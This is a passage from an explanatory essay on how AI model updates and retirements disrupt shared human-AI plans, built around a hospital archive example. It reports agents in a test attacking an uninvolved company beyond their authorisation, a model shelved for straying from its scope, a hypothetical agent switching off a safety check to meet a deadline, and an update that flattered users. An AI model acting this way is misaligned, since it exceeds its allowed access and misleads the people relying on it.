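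An update can therefore make a pair worse even if it makes the AI better. Yu and colleagues cite 2021 research by Gagan Bansal and others, which found that an AI optimised in isolation may not be the best one for people to work with. For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 records in the archive, 200 are handwritten and 800 are typed. The old agent gets 100 of the handwritten records wrong and all the typed ones right. Ana has noticed this, so she checks every handwritten record and ignores the rest. The agent is 90 per cent accurate, but the pair makes no errors.

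The new agent gets only 20 handwritten records and 40 typed ones wrong, so it is 94 per cent accurate. Ana goes on checking the handwritten records and corrects the 20. The other 40 errors, which are negative flips, stay in the archive because Ana has arranged her checks around the old version's mistakes. Training methods that preserve what the old version got right would help, but only if the developer used them.

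Ana and the old agent divided the work partly based on what she knew of its weak points, but neither of them wrote this down. The agent's notes might record that she checks handwritten records, but not that she does so because the old version was bad at them. When that reason disappeared, the plan included no instruction for her to stop checking them or to look elsewhere.

An experiment could directly measure how people adapt to a change of AI partner by replacing the AI after 15 of the 30 games. Some participants would keep the same AI, some would get a new one without warning, and others would be warned of the change. If the warned group recovered faster than the unwarned one, that would show that a warning helps people learn how the new AI plays as well as prepare for the change. The new AI should perform at least as well as the old one with people who have played with neither, because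 otherwise a drop in score might only mean that the new AI was a worse player.

Without waiting for such an experiment, Ana could use a few of her checks after an update to look at the kinds of records that the old version never got wrong. In the example, 5 per cent of the typed records now contain errors, so a random sample of 20 of them has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance.

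## What happened when deployed systems were changed

Developers often change deployed systems, and occasionally someone records what happened next. These records are messier than experiments because nobody assigned the users at random and the angriest users are the easiest to count. But the users had often relied on the system for months, whereas most of the laboratory tasks lasted minutes.

### A companion that changed the subject

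Replika is an app in which people talk to an AI companion, and about half its users treat the companion as a romantic partner. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company didn't alert users to the change. A companion that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why, or whether the old companion would come back.

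The study covered 12,793 posts written in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to about 141 a day, and positive posts from about 24 to about 60. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, and posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under 1 per cent of the total. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the change.

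Software sorted the posts by emotion, sometimes wrongly. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 60, the writer connected the sadness with changes in the companion. The posts also came from people keen enough to write on a forum. The size of the reaction among ordinary users is therefore uncertain.

Seven weeks after the update, the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. If the companion turned cold, participants rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, or 39 if they could go back to the original. If the companion stayed the same, the offer to go back raised mourning from 8 to 16. The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. In another experiment,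 even an update that only improved the companion's language skills produced somewhat more mourning than no change.

An announcement can therefore unsettle people even when nothing important has changed. If the developer tells Ana only that it has updated the agent, she may doubt the agent even though it is still keeping to the plan. A notice that described the change would help her more, and so would the option to finish the archive with the version that began it.

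Replika's users had lost a companion, but few of them had a project under way with it, so their grief is evidence of attachment rather than of a shared plan. They also found out about the change quickly, because the new Replika refused them the first time they flirted with it. Ana gets no such early sign, since her agent greets her as it always has.

### GPT-4o, changed, restored and retired

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. Users posted examples of it praising foolish ideas, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the update. OpenAI had not intended the flattery, so it had not warned users about it.

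*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release a sycophantic update. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases did not measure sycophancy, and it released the update. It later traced the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

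This account comes from the company that made the mistake, and most of the evidence of harm comes from examples that users chose to share. It is still useful to Ana because it shows that a developer can inspect an update, approve it in good faith and miss a change that users notice within days. A notice sent before this update would have told her about improvements. The rollback restored the model but could not undo what people had already done on its advice. If an IT colleague had talked an agreeable agent into deleting the old database, restoring the old weights would not have recovered the database.

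When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said users would get plenty of notice before any later retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day.

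Huiqian Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts to study the protest against the August replacement. Some of the people posting had become attached to GPT-4o as a companion, much like Replika's users, and others had built it into their work. Lai found that taking away people's choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts show that people can come to depend on a particular version for practical reasons, and that a successor with better test scores doesn't automatically make up for the loss. Because the sample consists of protesters, it can't be used to estimate how many users minded or to determine whether their work suffered.

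### Replacing the model in a working agent

Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming, resembles Ana's agent more than a companion does. People give it long jobs, schedule tasks for it and write scripts that call it. In these scripts and settings, they often name the model Codex should use.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and withdrew it from ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported beforehand that OpenAI was directing Codex users to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The change applied to people who signed in through a subscription, while those who used the API, through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models, could keep GPT-5.5. Jin (2026), in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, reported that ChatGPT would move its users to another model automatically, but Codex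 users would have to update their saved settings, agents, scheduled tasks and scripts themselves.

The retirement went ahead on the planned day. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's announcements, has a two-sentence entry on where the model had gone and the fact that the API was unaffected. The entry doesn't mention jobs that were under way. The best clue to what may have happened to them is a forecast about an earlier model, published on a personal blog. Shortly before GPT-5.4 left Codex in August, Vaughan's *GPT-5.4 Retires from Codex on 31 August* (2026) warned that workflows still naming it would "break silently or require manual intervention". It remains unknown how many jobs stopped in October and how many continued differently under another model.

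If the agent's settings name a model that no longer exists, Ana would be better off if the copying stopped than if the agent switched to another model automatically. She would lose some time, but she would learn that something had changed before the new model touched the archive. With an automatic switch, the copying would continue, and a different model would interpret her notes without her knowledge. The worst kind of stop would be a silent one in a task she never looks at, such as a weekly check that the old database is still running.

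On 23 November, OpenAI announced that it aimed to retire GPT-5.6 Sol, the replacement for GPT-5.5, from ChatGPT and Codex on 23 December, ten weeks after GPT-5.5 was retired. If Ana had moved to Sol in October and started her six-week job at a random point in those ten weeks, there would be a 60 per cent chance that the job was still running when Sol was retired.

The table compares how much notice OpenAI gave for several models. For GPT-5.5, the first date is the date of Jin's article, so the actual notice may have been slightly longer. Sol's departure date is OpenAI's target.

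| Model | Announced | Withdrawn | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 |
| o3, from ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4, from Codex | 31 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5, from ChatGPT and Codex | by 17 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | at least 27 |
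| GPT-5.6 Sol, from ChatGPT and Codex | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | 30 |

Someone who had just started a six-week (42-day) job when the notice came could have finished it on the same model only if that model was o3. Thirty days is enough to settle the duplicate patients with the old version, but not to finish the archive.

### What developers promise

Developers make some promises about change, but they don't promise to keep a user's plan intact. The strongest protection they offer is a fixed version of the model. OpenAI wrote of GPT-5.5's retirement that "This change does not affect API access", so a hospital whose agent used the API could have continued with the same model. But that statement covers only one retirement and doesn't guarantee how long the model will stay available.

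A model's name does not always refer to a fixed version, even in the API. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, a lighter model, in both ChatGPT and the API to make its replies clearer and more natural, without changing its name. Quartz (2026) reported that software accesses this model through the identifier "chat-latest", which suggests that the version can change. OpenAI also sells access to dated snapshots of many models, and Ana's hospital would need one to keep the same version. But a snapshot fixes only the model, so whoever runs the agent could still change the agent's software or instructions.

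The same name can also cover two models at once. On 29 October, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people who use ChatGPT free or on its cheapest plan. It left the main GPT-6 model unchanged for Plus and Pro subscribers, but ChatGPT can switch them to the updated one when they reach their message limit. A subscriber could therefore start a conversation with one version and continue it with the other.

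Notice periods vary from model to model. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, though it announced both together, so a user could not have worked out one period from the other. OpenAI's wording for Sol, "We're targeting December 23", leaves the company free to choose another day. In its developer documentation, Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, which would cover Ana's six weeks. That promise applies only to retirement, so it would not help her if the model changed in some other way.

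The notices also leave most of the work to the user. In its announcement about GPT-5.4, OpenAI (2026) told people to update their "custom agents, and scheduled tasks" before the cutoff, and named a replacement for each model. Someone with a single script can do this in a minute. Ana would have to change the model name and then find out whether the replacement handles "last check" as the old version did, which OpenAI cannot do for her.

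Some developers also promise to keep old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about its successors. Preserving the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, as Replika's owner did, but Anthropic did not promise to keep every old model running for customers or to act on the preferences. The interviews do not cover work that a user has left unfinished with the model, such as an archive.

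Developers also publish statements of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which is relevant to an agent that promises reminders it cannot send. In October, it reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, revised its guidance on memory, oversight and side effects, and changed some default behaviour.

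If the agent deleted the old database without telling Ana, she could cite the guidance on communicating side effects in such a document when she complained. But a statement of what a developer wants is weak evidence of what a particular model will do. OpenAI also revised this document twice in under eleven weeks, and a user who relied on one of the old defaults would have had to notice the change and adjust.

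All these promises come from the developer, which is not a party to the plan. They help Ana mainly with scheduling. She could choose a dated snapshot, check that it won't be retired until after week six, and leave a margin in case the work overruns.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also depart from a plan when nobody has changed the agent. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that, during a test of hacking skills in July 2026, a large group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. If so, they were still pursuing the task OpenAI had given them, but by means nobody had authorised.

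Two months later, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted before customers could depend on the model. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presented as an improvement on its predecessors.

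Neither case gives a rate that Ana could apply to her agent. The July agents were taking a hacking test, and the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't include how often it strayed on ordinary office work. The cases do show that an agent's stated plan is incomplete evidence of what it will do, even when the agent means to carry it out. An agent that says "I will move the archive by Friday" and stays firmly committed to that goal might still borrow another department's storage or switch off a safety check to meet the deadline. In Bratman's terms, its intention would be stable, but its sub-plans would no longer mesh with Ana's.

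So Ana should ask what the agent will leave alone as well as what it will do. For the few actions that would be hard to undo, she can rely on permissions the hospital sets, like the software rule that blocks the shutdown command, instead of the agent's answer. Limiting every action this way would be tiresome, because Ana would have to approve even file names.

### Keeping goals and plans current

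Even with a stable model and sensible permissions, a plan made in week one can be out of date by week four. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper on what they call coordination continuity, the extent to which people and agents keep a workable basis for acting together as the work goes on. They argue that shared access to the same files is not enough, because a file can stay the same while its significance changes.

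They base this partly on three groups they studied during 2026. A scientific team had an agent ask its members structured questions, one at a time, before any analysis began. Three people who had thought they agreed gave three different answers to one question. A machine-learning team relied on regular meetings, and between meetings its members could pursue what they believed was the same objective while understanding it differently. The third group was the researchers themselves, who kept their goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts in a shared repository for their agents. They found that the goals, which the agents read first, often stayed as originally written while the researchers' thinking changed.

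Lindley and colleagues propose that teams record their goals, their plans and commitments, and who can do and decide what. Each record also needs a status, which can change and which people may disagree about. A goal may be current or historical, a plan upheld or superseded, a decision accepted or opposed, and a participant fit or unfit for its role. The team then needs ways to notice and correct a doubtful status, such as a question from the agent or a note explaining why somebody changed the plan.

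They describe the work as a cycle of building a shared basis, acting on it, drifting apart and rebuilding. Not all drift needs repair, but it does need attention at what they call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a record whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people. Turning off Ana's old database is an obvious example, while copying one more batch usually isn't.

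From this they draw eight recommendations for designers:

- Help people and agents judge whether a stored record still holds, instead of just retrieving it.
- Make clear who knows what, who can do what and who must check what.
- Show uncertainty, and keep disagreements that do no harm.
- Record the reasons for decisions, but only where losing them would make a decision hard to assess later.
- Have agents ask for clarification, and make it easy for people to correct them.
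- Help the team maintain its habits, such as how it marks an agent's contributions.
- Show the status of a record to those who need it, without telling everyone everything.
- Prompt people to rebuild their shared understanding before consequential actions, above all when work changes hands.

Nobody has tested whether teams that follow these recommendations do better. Lindley and colleagues write that the framework "has not yet been prospectively tested" and that their cases illustrate it but don't confirm it. Two of the groups were small, the third was their own, and AI helped with the analysis. They also cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and others, which found that files of background context made agents more expensive to run and did not generally help them succeed. Keeping better records could add work and bring little benefit. A fair test would give some teams prompts at consequential moments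 and others none, then compare their harmful mistakes and the time they spent answering questions.

Their framework is strongest when the work changes and the records lag behind. With retraining, Ana's notes stay current but the model that reads them changes, so a system that checked only for stale records would find nothing wrong. The framework could accommodate this, because one of its statuses records whether a participant still fits its role. An update could set the agent's status to "uncertain" until Ana had tested the new version. Lindley and colleagues recommend rebuilding whenever work changes hands, and replacing a model is a change of hands even if the product keeps its name.

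Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) also noticed the same lack of support for commitments. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, they write that connecting agents to tools does not establish which commitments are shared, or how a plan should change when a participant cannot do its part. Agents in older research on teamwork reasoned about these questions explicitly, and Mirsky and colleagues think language-model agents need something comparable. They propose that the software coordinating the agents keep a list of responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside its record of what has been done, so that a failure leads the participants to revise the plan instead of just triggering another call to the model.

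This too is a proposal, but Ana could try a simple version of it now. Her list might have three entries: the old database stays on until she has checked the last batch, nobody merges duplicates without asking her, and only she can cancel either rule. She could go through the list with the new version whenever the software stops the copying for an update. The model could still change without a change of name, and she would then depend on the developer to tell her.
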